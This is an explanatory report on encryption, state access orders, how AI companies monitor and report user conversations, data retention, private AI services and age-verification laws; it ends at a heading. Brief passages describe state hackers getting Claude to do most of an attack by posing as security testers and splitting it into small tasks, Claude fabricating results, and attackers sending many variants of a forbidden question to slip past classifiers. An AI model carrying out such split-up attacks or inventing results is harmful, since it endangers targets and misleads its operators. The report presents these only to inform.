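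The Parliament's version is less intrusive. It would expose far fewer innocent people and would not affect encryption, but investigators would lose some initial leads. Governments can also pursue AI-generated material without scanning anyone's messages, by making it a crime to produce or possess it. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced a deal in June on a separate directive that creates new technological offences and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases.

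### Britain's secret order to Apple

The EU has fought over scanning largely in public, partly because of leaks, while Britain used a law under which orders are meant to stay secret. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary serve a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the ability to hand over data when it receives a warrant. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not disclose it.

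In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice the month before. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that end-to-end encrypts a customer's iCloud backups, photographs and notes, and reportedly covered customers anywhere in the world. Backups matter for messaging because, although iMessage encrypts a conversation between two phones, an ordinary iCloud backup can contain a copy of the key to the stored messages. Apple can open that backup if a court orders it to, and so can anyone who breaks into the system that holds Apple's keys.

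On 21 February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new customers in Britain rather than build the backdoor, and said that existing users there would have to turn it off. It also brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the judges refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. The American government objected that the order would expose its own citizens. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand.

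In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users' data. This limit would answer the American objection but would not make British users any safer. The Home Office neither confirms nor denies individual orders, so the public learns whether one is in force only through a leak, a court ruling or a change in the product.

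The order weakened encryption even though Apple refused to comply with it as written. Honest customers in Britain lost protection against thieves and foreign spies, but criminals could still keep their backups encrypted by moving them to another service.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

Governments that ask for access usually promise that only authorised officials will use it. American telephone networks are a test of that promise, because since 1994 the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required telephone companies to build networks on which they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

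In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telecoms companies and might have had access for months to the systems the companies use for such wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed much of this in November. They said hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to American court orders. A foreign intelligence service with a list of wiretap targets would know which of its agents the FBI had discovered. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected companies.

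CISA, an American government agency, then advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, because the hackers could not read such messages from inside the telephone network. Police agencies had complained about this technology for years.

The case shows that intruders who reach a network will find the police access system valuable, and that large, well-funded companies could not keep them out of it. It does not prove everything that critics take from it. The FBI and CISA did not say that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems, and later government advisories described attacks on routers through known flaws that companies had failed to fix. Even with no wiretap law, the hackers could still have stolen call records and listened to unencrypted calls.

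An older case is closer to what the critics fear. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They secretly switched on interception functions that the manufacturer had built into the telephone exchanges for lawful wiretaps.

### What AI-assisted hacking changes

Both intrusions needed skilled people with plenty of time. AI may reduce the skill and time such attacks need. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in for a few decisions. Claude also made up some results, including passwords that did not work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing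 how capable its product is, but its account also exposed a failure of its safeguards.

The security specialists Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier had warned the month before, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), that AI could soon find and exploit flaws faster than defenders respond. They also thought defenders could use the same tools to find and fix their own mistakes, which might eventually favour defence.

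Their essay is about accidental flaws, but the outlook is worse for backdoors. When AI helps a company find an accidental flaw, the company can remove it. The company cannot remove a backdoor that the law requires, and attackers know the backdoor exists before they start looking. Better AI tools therefore help both attackers and defenders with accidental flaws, but defenders can only use them to guard a required backdoor more closely. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is.

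Supporters of police access reply that companies already protect very valuable secrets, such as the keys they use to sign software updates. A thief with Apple's signing key could do at least as much damage as one with a police access key. But a company can keep a signing key in a guarded room and use it on a few planned occasions, with several employees watching. Police forces across a country would need access many times a day at short notice, and every request would pass through people and software that an attacker could deceive.

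## Who reads conversations with AI systems, and when are they reported?

Software checks what people type into ChatGPT and Claude, and company staff can read the conversations it flags. The company then decides whether to call the police. Neither Canada nor the United States has a national law that requires an AI company to report a threat of violence. After a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, the Canadian government introduced a bill that would make companies disclose how they make these decisions, but would still let them decide whether to call the police.

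End-to-end encryption stops a messaging company from reading its users' conversations, but it can't stop an AI company, because the company's model is at one end of the conversation. The user's prompt is encrypted in transit, and the company's server decrypts it so that the model can answer.

### From the prompt to the police

Suppose a novelist asks ChatGPT how a character in her thriller might plan a shooting. OpenAI trains the model to discuss violence but to leave out details that would help someone commit it. Separate software also examines the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, hash-matching, blocklists and reasoning models among the tools. A pattern across several conversations can raise concern even if each message looks harmless.

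If the software flags the novelist, a trained reviewer reads the exchange with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in her behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of OpenAI's rules or ask for a closer look. If there is a breach, OpenAI may ban her account. It may also ban her other accounts and try to stop her from opening new ones, though she can appeal.

Most cases end there. If one suggests serious harm in the real world, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company made more than 200 referrals between July and September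 2026 but published no earlier figure for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI also gave no breakdown, so nobody outside the company knows how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

Anthropic describes a similar process for the conversations it stores from its most capable models. By default, no employee can read them. If software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to its chief executive, and found no published threshold for either.

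These referrals need no court order, because the company volunteers the information. The rule is stricter when police approach the company first. Since January 2026, OpenAI's policy has been to give governments user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI reported 13 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Requests have grown elevenfold in 18 months but remain very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

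### How long the companies keep conversations

OpenAI keeps a consumer's saved chats until she deletes them, then normally erases them within 30 days. Anthropic also normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but it can keep content it has flagged for up to two years, and it can store a user's chats for up to five years if she lets it train its models on them.

Businesses can get stricter terms, such as zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither the prompts nor the answers once the model has replied. Law firms and hospitals want this because a provider can't leak conversations it hasn't stored.

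Anthropic has restricted zero data retention for its most powerful models. Reports that Mythos 5 came with compulsory 30-day storage are correct. Anthropic confirms in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers a "Mythos-class" model. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic already stored ordinary consumers' chats, so nothing changed for them.

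Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that the model will answer one. A classifier that checks each request separately may let the successful one through, but software that can review the whole series will probably detect the attack.

Business customers objected to the rule, and Willing (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from it. The article's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. In *Covered Models*, which includes models designated as late as 9 November 2026, Anthropic still sets a 30-day retention minimum by default. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the Fable models without storage for their own internal business applications. Anthropic then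 wants to move them to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which allows the data to be stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated safety monitoring would continue, so the move would mainly change who holds the log.

### Does monitoring catch anyone?

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes a hacking campaign that the company attributed to the Chinese state. Anthropic named the group behind it GTG-1002. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, so that Claude never saw the whole plan. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent. During that time it banned accounts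 as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and shared what it had learned with the authorities.

The case supports the argument for keeping logs. A security tester might have sent any one of these requests, and only the series revealed an attack. Without stored conversations, Anthropic would have found it much harder to tell the victims what had happened.

But Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it published little technical evidence that outsiders could check. It also did not explain exactly what revealed the campaign. Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, and a provider can count requests without reading them. If the volume alone exposed the campaign, the case is better evidence for monitoring traffic than for storing what people write.

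In a Florida case, a referral from OpenAI led to the arrest of a man who was stalking his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, the 25-year-old told ChatGPT in detail how he would rape and murder her, and said he would kill her before the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI. In May 2026 federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages, and officers who checked on the woman learned that he had been harassing her by telephone, text and social media. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but he was already harassing her, and the police had evidence besides the chats.

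### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police said that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then went to a school and killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. CP24 (2026) reported 27 injured. On 21 February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

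OpenAI's software had flagged the account, and the company's staff had then read the conversations. According to one of the lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the law firm that represents victims, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some of them wanted to call the Canadian police.

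OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold then required. The company also told the Globe and Mail that referring people to the police too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

The victims' lawyers give a different account in thirty complaints filed on 2 September. The complaints allege that the safety team found a credible threat and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that officials responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls this false and denies that public relations played any part in such decisions. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI has asked the American judge to send the cases to Canada, where most of the witnesses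 are, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). British Columbia also sued the company in California on 21 September.

After OpenAI banned the shooter from ChatGPT, she opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. OpenAI had thought her dangerous enough to ban, but it lost track of her by doing so, and because it had made no referral, nobody else was monitoring her on its behalf.

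O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under its newer criteria if it found the account today. She said the company had revised those criteria "several months" before her letter, which was probably before the shooting, but she did not mention any attempt to re-examine accounts it had already banned. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

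### What Canada's bill would require

Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI to a meeting two days before the letter. On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would create a Digital Safety Commission with power over social media, chatbots and some other online services. The bill's text, as published by the Parliament of Canada, addresses chatbot users' threats of violence in three ways.

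- The commission would have to issue guidelines, covering chatbots and all the other regulated services, on when a company should notify the RCMP that someone may kill or seriously injure another person.
- A company would have to tell the commission what criteria it uses for referrals, how many it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. It would publish most of this, but not the circumstances.
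- If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

The guidelines would apply where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk. OpenAI's threshold in 2025 also required the danger to be imminent, so a company that followed such guidelines would refer more people. But the guidelines would not create a duty. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked for a national reporting threshold and said in Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026) that the bill fell short of this. Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible, replied that OpenAI already had a reporting protocol and had made "an egregious human error".

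Under another clause, nothing in the bill requires companies to search proactively for harmful content. This protects chatbot users less than it appears to, because a service can interrupt someone who announces a murder only if software is scanning the conversation. However, a program could detect the threat and show the user a helpline without storing the conversation or passing it to a human reader. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not private conversations with a chatbot.

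The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will go much further, because unclear duties and large fines give them every incentive to monitor more and disclose more to the police. Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* puts the administrative penalty at up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. The guidelines are not binding, so a company could not be penalised merely for declining to call the RCMP, but a cautious lawyer may well advise it to follow them anyway. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill engages.

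The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 1 December, when Miller said he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. It must still pass the Commons and the Senate.

### Should companies have a duty to report?

People who want a legal duty to report distrust the companies' judgement. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. A company may fear bad publicity, the loss of users or the cost of investigations, and under present law it can choose the reporting threshold that suits it.

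There are precedents for taking that choice away. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. American law also requires online providers to report apparent child abuse material that they find to the clearing house NCMEC. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Few people argue that companies should be free not to report such material.

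Threats are harder to recognise than abuse images. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript, which may be a confession, a joke or a draft of a novel. Attackers are also so rare that even a process with few errors can refer mostly innocent people, the same problem that makes classifiers unreliable for rare messages. If, for illustration, 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack, a process that wrongly refers one innocent person in 100,000, even after human review, will send the police about 5,000 false reports. Even if it catches every attacker, about 98 per cent of its referrals will be wrong, and each of those can send armed officers to an innocent person's home.

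A legal penalty would push companies to over-report, because they would be penalized for missing an attacker but not for a mistaken referral. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to American banks, which must report large cash transactions. In one year, it says, banks made 28 million reports at a cost of $59 billion, which led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority. That count leaves out any use other agencies made of the reports, so it understates the benefit. Still, Congress concluded in 2001 that the volume of reports was interfering with law enforcement.

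Cato also expects people to ask fewer questions if they know a company is cataloguing their questions for possible government review. Security researchers need to ask how attacks work, and someone with violent thoughts may need to tell somebody about them before getting help. There is some evidence of this effect outside AI. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance programmes. Nobody has shown a similar effect among chatbot users, and probably few of them know the companies' policies.

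The remaining objection is that the companies would become a private police force. A detective normally needs a warrant to read someone's private correspondence, but a company can read its own logs and pass on what it finds. If the state ordered a company to search its logs, American courts might treat the company as an agent of the government and require a warrant. The American law on child abuse material avoids this by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian policy centre, opposes simply requiring companies to monitor private conversations and report them to the police. It would prefer rules on how companies design their chatbots.

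A legal duty to report would have changed the outcome in June 2025 only if its threshold had been lower than OpenAI's. If the law had required companies to report "credible and imminent" plans, the same reviewers could lawfully have made the same decision. A lower threshold might have led police to visit the shooter eight months before the attack, but it would also have sent them to many people who were not dangerous. Nobody can weigh these effects yet because OpenAI does not publish the outcomes of its referrals.

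The best part of Bill C-34 is its disclosure rules, which would make the reporting thresholds and the number of referrals public. The cybersecurity specialist David Bruno supports the bill in his opinion article *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026). He rejects both a rule to report every disturbing conversation and a private threshold that nobody can examine. The bill would be more useful if it also required the police to record how many referrals led to someone who needed to be stopped or helped.

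### The court order that stopped deletion

Stored conversations can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI, claiming that training models on the newspaper's articles infringed its copyright. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT was reproducing their work, and worried that OpenAI was erasing evidence whenever it deleted a chat.

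On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that ordinary users had chosen to delete, as well as chats in the temporary mode, which OpenAI had promised to erase within 30 days. These users were not parties to the case or suspected of anything. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI kept those it had already saved.

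The publishers then sought a sample of older conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them, after removing details that could identify users, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The court relied on the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the data. These safeguards help, but a person who describes her illness, her employer and her divorce in one conversation may be recognisable without her name.

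The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. If a company promises to delete data in 30 days, a court can still order it to keep any data it has not yet deleted. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models has the same weakness, and its policy expressly allows longer storage when the law requires it.

### AI services that cannot read the conversation

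An AI model normally needs the prompt in readable form, so the encryption method used in messaging apps will not work unchanged. Confidential computing lets a remote machine process the prompt while hiding it from the machine's operator.

1. When the server starts, its processor sets aside a protected area of memory and computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded there, so that any change to the software will show.
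2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The user's app checks the signature and compares the hash with that of published code. This check is called remote attestation.
3. If they match, the app encrypts the prompt with a key that only the protected area can use.
4. The model runs inside the protected area, which encrypts the answer and sends it back. If the published code contains no instruction to save the conversation, nothing remains when it ends.

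With these hardware protections, the user no longer has to trust the operator's promise about its logs, but she must trust the chip manufacturer and trust that someone competent has inspected the code. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated such protections, so her privacy still depends partly on who can enter the data centre.

**Apple's Private Cloud Compute**, announced in June 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone's processor. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software matches an entry in a public log, where researchers can inspect it. Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a running server, and the servers erase each request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential proves that the phone may use the service without identifying its owner.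 The model can still refuse a dangerous request, but Apple cannot review the conversation later, link it to the same person's other requests or tell the police who sent it.

**Confer**, launched in December 2025 by Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the encrypted messenger Signal, applies the idea to a general chatbot. It runs open-weight models in protected hardware, and the user's device checks the software before sending anything. Confer saves the chat history encrypted with keys that only the user's devices hold. It knows who has an account and could close it for heavy traffic or an unpaid bill, but it cannot read conversations to check whether a user is planning a murder. A court could order Confer to hand over the stored chats but would get only encrypted text.

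**Lumo**, which the Swiss company Proton launched in July 2025, offers a weaker guarantee. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that only Proton's AI servers can open it. Those servers decrypt it, run an open-weight model and, according to Proton, keep no log. Proton then stores the chat in a form that only the user can decrypt, so staff cannot review old conversations or hand them to police. However, the prompt is readable on Proton's servers while the model works, and the user has no hardware check that would reveal a change in the software. The risk is practical because in 2021 a Swiss order compelled Proton to start recording the internet address of a French climate activist who used its email service. Proton did not normally keep such records.

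Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), finds patterns across many conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries together. Claude then describes each group, and the system discards groups with too few users or conversations. An analyst can see that many people are asking about tax returns, for example, without reading anyone's chat. On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the right pattern about 94 per cent of the time.

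Clio can reveal coordinated misuse. Anthropic's safety staff used it to find and remove a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, which means someone was able to trace the results back to accounts. But analysts who see only the group descriptions cannot identify one person planning a shooting, because Clio discards the smallest groups. The underlying conversations remain on Anthropic's servers, so a court could still demand them.

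| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt? | Checks that remain possible | Checks that become impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | The provider's software, and staff if it is flagged | All | None |
| Zero data retention | The provider's software, while the model answers | Refusals and real-time classifiers | Later review of conversations and searches for patterns across past requests |
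| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Software in protected hardware | Refusals and checks built into the published software | Human review, linking requests to a person, referral to police |
| Confer | Software in protected hardware | Refusals, built-in checks and account limits | Human review and referral based on what the user wrote |
| Lumo | Proton's servers, while the model answers | Refusals and real-time checks | Review of stored chats |
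| Clio, group descriptions only | Anthropic's software; analysts see descriptions of groups | Detection of common or coordinated misuse | Detection of a lone dangerous user |

Protected hardware can still allow some safety measures. A provider could run a classifier inside it and publish the code, so that users know what the classifier looks for and what happens when it finds something. The crisis interruption in Bill C-34 could work this way, without any employee seeing the conversation. The software could also report extreme cases to a human reviewer, but the service would then no longer be private for the users it reported, and a government could press the provider to report more kinds of cases, as with client-side scanning.

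A group like GTG-1002 would be much harder to catch. The group gave a false reason for its requests and spread the attack over many of them, so the protected software would need to keep a long record of each customer's activity, which these services exist to avoid. A provider could instead offer private access only to less capable models and keep logs for those that can carry out serious attacks. Anthropic's rule for Mythos-class models already does roughly this. But because the rule depends on how capable the model is, it covers a hospital that wants the best system for its patients' records as well as a hacker.

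## Must people prove their age or identity to use AI?

Most people can still use AI without proving their age or identity. No US federal law requires adults to prove either to a chatbot, and California's age law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires no proof of the age a phone's owner types in. China does require users to provide their real identities. OpenAI and Anthropic also ask some customers for identity documents before unlocking advanced features for cybersecurity or biology.

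Proof of age, proof of identity and proof of being human are different requirements. A bar needs to know only that a customer is over 18, but her driving licence also shows her name, address and date of birth. Age assurance is any method of checking or estimating age, from a declaration to a face scan, and it need not identify anyone. Proof of identity ties an account to a named person whom the police can find. Proof of being human shows that an account belongs to a person, and usually that the same person doesn't hold many others. A rule may also use other facts about users, as an order of June 2026 did when it made access depend on their nationality.

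### Proof of age in American law

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the White House asks Congress for "commercially reasonable, privacy protective, age-assurance requirements" on AI services that minors are likely to use. Its only example is parental attestation, in which a parent vouches for the child's age. The framework doesn't mention identity documents or explain how a service would verify that the person vouching is a parent. The Daily Signal reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, described age assurance in app stores that would let parents approve their children's apps. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, welcomed the framework but warned against "ID mandates". The framework contains only recommendations, which Congress has not enacted. According to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors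 Online* (2026), both chambers considered bills on minors online this year, but none became law.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the best-known of those bills, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. The first draft would have made users of almost every chatbot open an account and prove their age. An amendment then limited the age checks to AI companions, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

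The amended *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would still end anonymous use of these companions. Every user would need an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the owners proved they were adults, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies could accept a government document, document-based age information from a bank, app store or operating system, or any other "commercially reasonable method", which leaves room for better technology. Anyone found to be under 18 would lose access, and each violation could cost a company $250,000.

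How many people this would affect depends on what counts as a companion. The bill defines one as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, and that also shows affection, presents itself as a character or "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general assistant that remembers a woman's divorce and comforts her over several weeks might qualify. A company unsure whether the definition covers its chatbot could check all its users, so the amendment narrowed the bill less than it appears.

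Hawley argues for the bill by citing children who died or harmed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Some of their parents watched the vote, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Supporters want proof of age because the ban achieves little if a child can get past the check by typing a false birthday. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, counters that companions can also serve minors as tutors or coaches and that the bill shuts parents out of the decision. EFF objected that the bill does not provide for parental consent or for an appeal when the system gets someone's age wrong, and the amended text still has neither. Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future called the bill "a Trojan horse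 for universal online ID checks", in Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. That description fits the first draft better than the amended one. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but worried about the security of the data.

The full Senate did not vote on the GUARD Act this year, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors come from both parties, so they may well reintroduce it.

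The Kids Online Safety Act, another Senate bill, stalled in September. It states that platforms need not verify ages, but it would give them duties to users they know, or should know, are minors. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* cites a warning from the Congressional Research Service that companies might adopt age checks anyway to comply. The bill would also order a federal study of checking a user's age once, on the device, and California has already passed a law based on a version of that idea.

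### California's age signal

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, on 13 October 2025 and amendments to it, AB 1856 (text in GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026), on 10 September 2026. When a parent sets up a child's phone, the operating system must ask for the child's age or birth date. When an app later requests it, the system sends a signal giving the user's age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or at least 18. App developers, including makers of chatbot apps, must request this signal when someone downloads and opens the app, and must generally treat the range it gives as the user's. By 1 July 2027, operating systems must also let owners of devices set up before 2027 enter an age.

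Nobody has to upload a document or scan a face, as IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill* also notes. The signal carries no name, and the law forbids companies to share it for other purposes or to request it when no law requires them to. It does reveal slightly more than an age range, because the law lets developers repeat the request periodically. A developer that asked every day would learn a child's exact birthday when the child moved into the next age bracket.

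Declared ages are unreliable because people lie. Trusted Future (2026) cites research by Ofcom, the British regulator, which found that a third of children had given social media companies a false age and that two-thirds of under-13s on social media had joined with a parent's direct help. California's system should stop children who lie on their own, because an adult enters the age when setting up the phone, but it will not stop parents who help their children lie. A declared age also would not satisfy the GUARD Act, a bill that accepts an age from an operating system only if the system has checked a document.

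EFF (2026) fears that the fines, up to $7,500 per affected child for an intentional violation, will push operating system providers and app stores to demand documents, which the law doesn't require. That could happen, but the amended law removes much of the pressure by protecting companies that make a good-faith effort from liability for a wrong age signal. EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after legislators exempted open-source operating systems and gave up a plan to extend the scheme to browsers and websites, but it still considers AB 1043 unconstitutional.

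Another clause worries me more for chatbots. If a developer has "clear and convincing" internal information that the signal is wrong, it must use that information instead. The law's examples are account settings and ages supplied by a parent, but other information can count too. A child who tells a chatbot that she is in fourth grade, on a phone registered to an adult, may have given the company such information. The company can act on it only if software checks the conversation for signs of her age.

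OpenAI already estimates age this way without a legal order. In January 2026 it began rolling out software that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signs such as when they are active and how they use the service. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can correct the mistake with a selfie or an identity document. Most users never have to prove their age, but the company monitors everyone's behaviour instead.

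### The Discord breach

Mistaken age estimates also lead companies to collect identity documents, because users send them in to appeal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had accessed data held by an outside customer-service contractor, and that photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents might have been exposed. Many of these users had sent in a passport or driving licence to appeal against a decision that they were too young. The leak came from the support system, where staff handled such exceptions and the documents had accumulated, and not from Discord's usual age check. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, cites the breach as an example of the risks that have led lawmakers to move age checks from individual sites to devices.

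The GUARD Act would require companies to collect as little data as possible and to keep it no longer than "reasonably necessary" to verify age or comply with the law. Letting companies keep data to comply with the law weakens this limit, because a company facing a $250,000 penalty for each violation has a reason to keep a user's identity document as evidence that it checked their age. A rule that let companies keep only the result and date of the check would be safer.

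### Real names in South Korea and China

From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post, usually with the 13-digit registration number that the state gives every resident. Users could still post under a nickname once the site had identified them. In 2009 the government extended the requirement to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Google refused to apply it to the Korean version of YouTube and switched off uploads and comments there. Users could get around this by changing their country setting.

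The law was meant to reduce abuse, but the measured effect was small. The Korea Communications Commission found that malicious comments fell from 13.9 per cent of the total in 2007 to 13.0 per cent a year later, and some of that fall may have had other causes. Daegon Cho, an economist who studied a political discussion forum, found a clearer decline in swearing and other uninhibited language, along with a temporary drop in participation. So the law probably made some people more polite.

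In July 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of the Nate portal and the Cyworld social network in South Korea, a country of some 50 million people. The data included names, telephone numbers and encrypted registration numbers, which, unlike passwords, were then almost impossible to change. Korean sites had collected registration numbers before 2007, so the law was not the only cause, but it had made collecting them compulsory.

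The constitutional court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly, noted that users had moved to foreign sites, and held that the burden on free expression outweighed the benefit.

The Korean results don't fully apply to AI. Insults are often impulsive. Someone planning a cyberattack has more to fear from giving their real name than someone insulting a politician, and more reason to give a false one. But the evidence on breaches applies directly to any collection of identity documents.

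China has kept its real-name system and applies it to AI. The draft of its generative AI rules, published in April 2023, would have made providers require users' real identities. The final version, in force since August 2023, omits that requirement, but separate rules on "deep synthesis" (software that generates text, images, sound or video) have required providers since January 2023 to authenticate users by mobile number, identity card or similar means. Users typically sign up with a phone number. Because China requires identification to buy a SIM card, the police can trace the number to a person even if the AI company never learns that person's name.

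Since July 2025, China has also offered a national online identity service, which is officially voluntary. Citizens register with the state and receive a code that they can show to websites in place of their details. This protects them from careless or dishonest companies but not from the government, which runs the service and can connect the code to them.

### Identity checks by OpenAI and Anthropic

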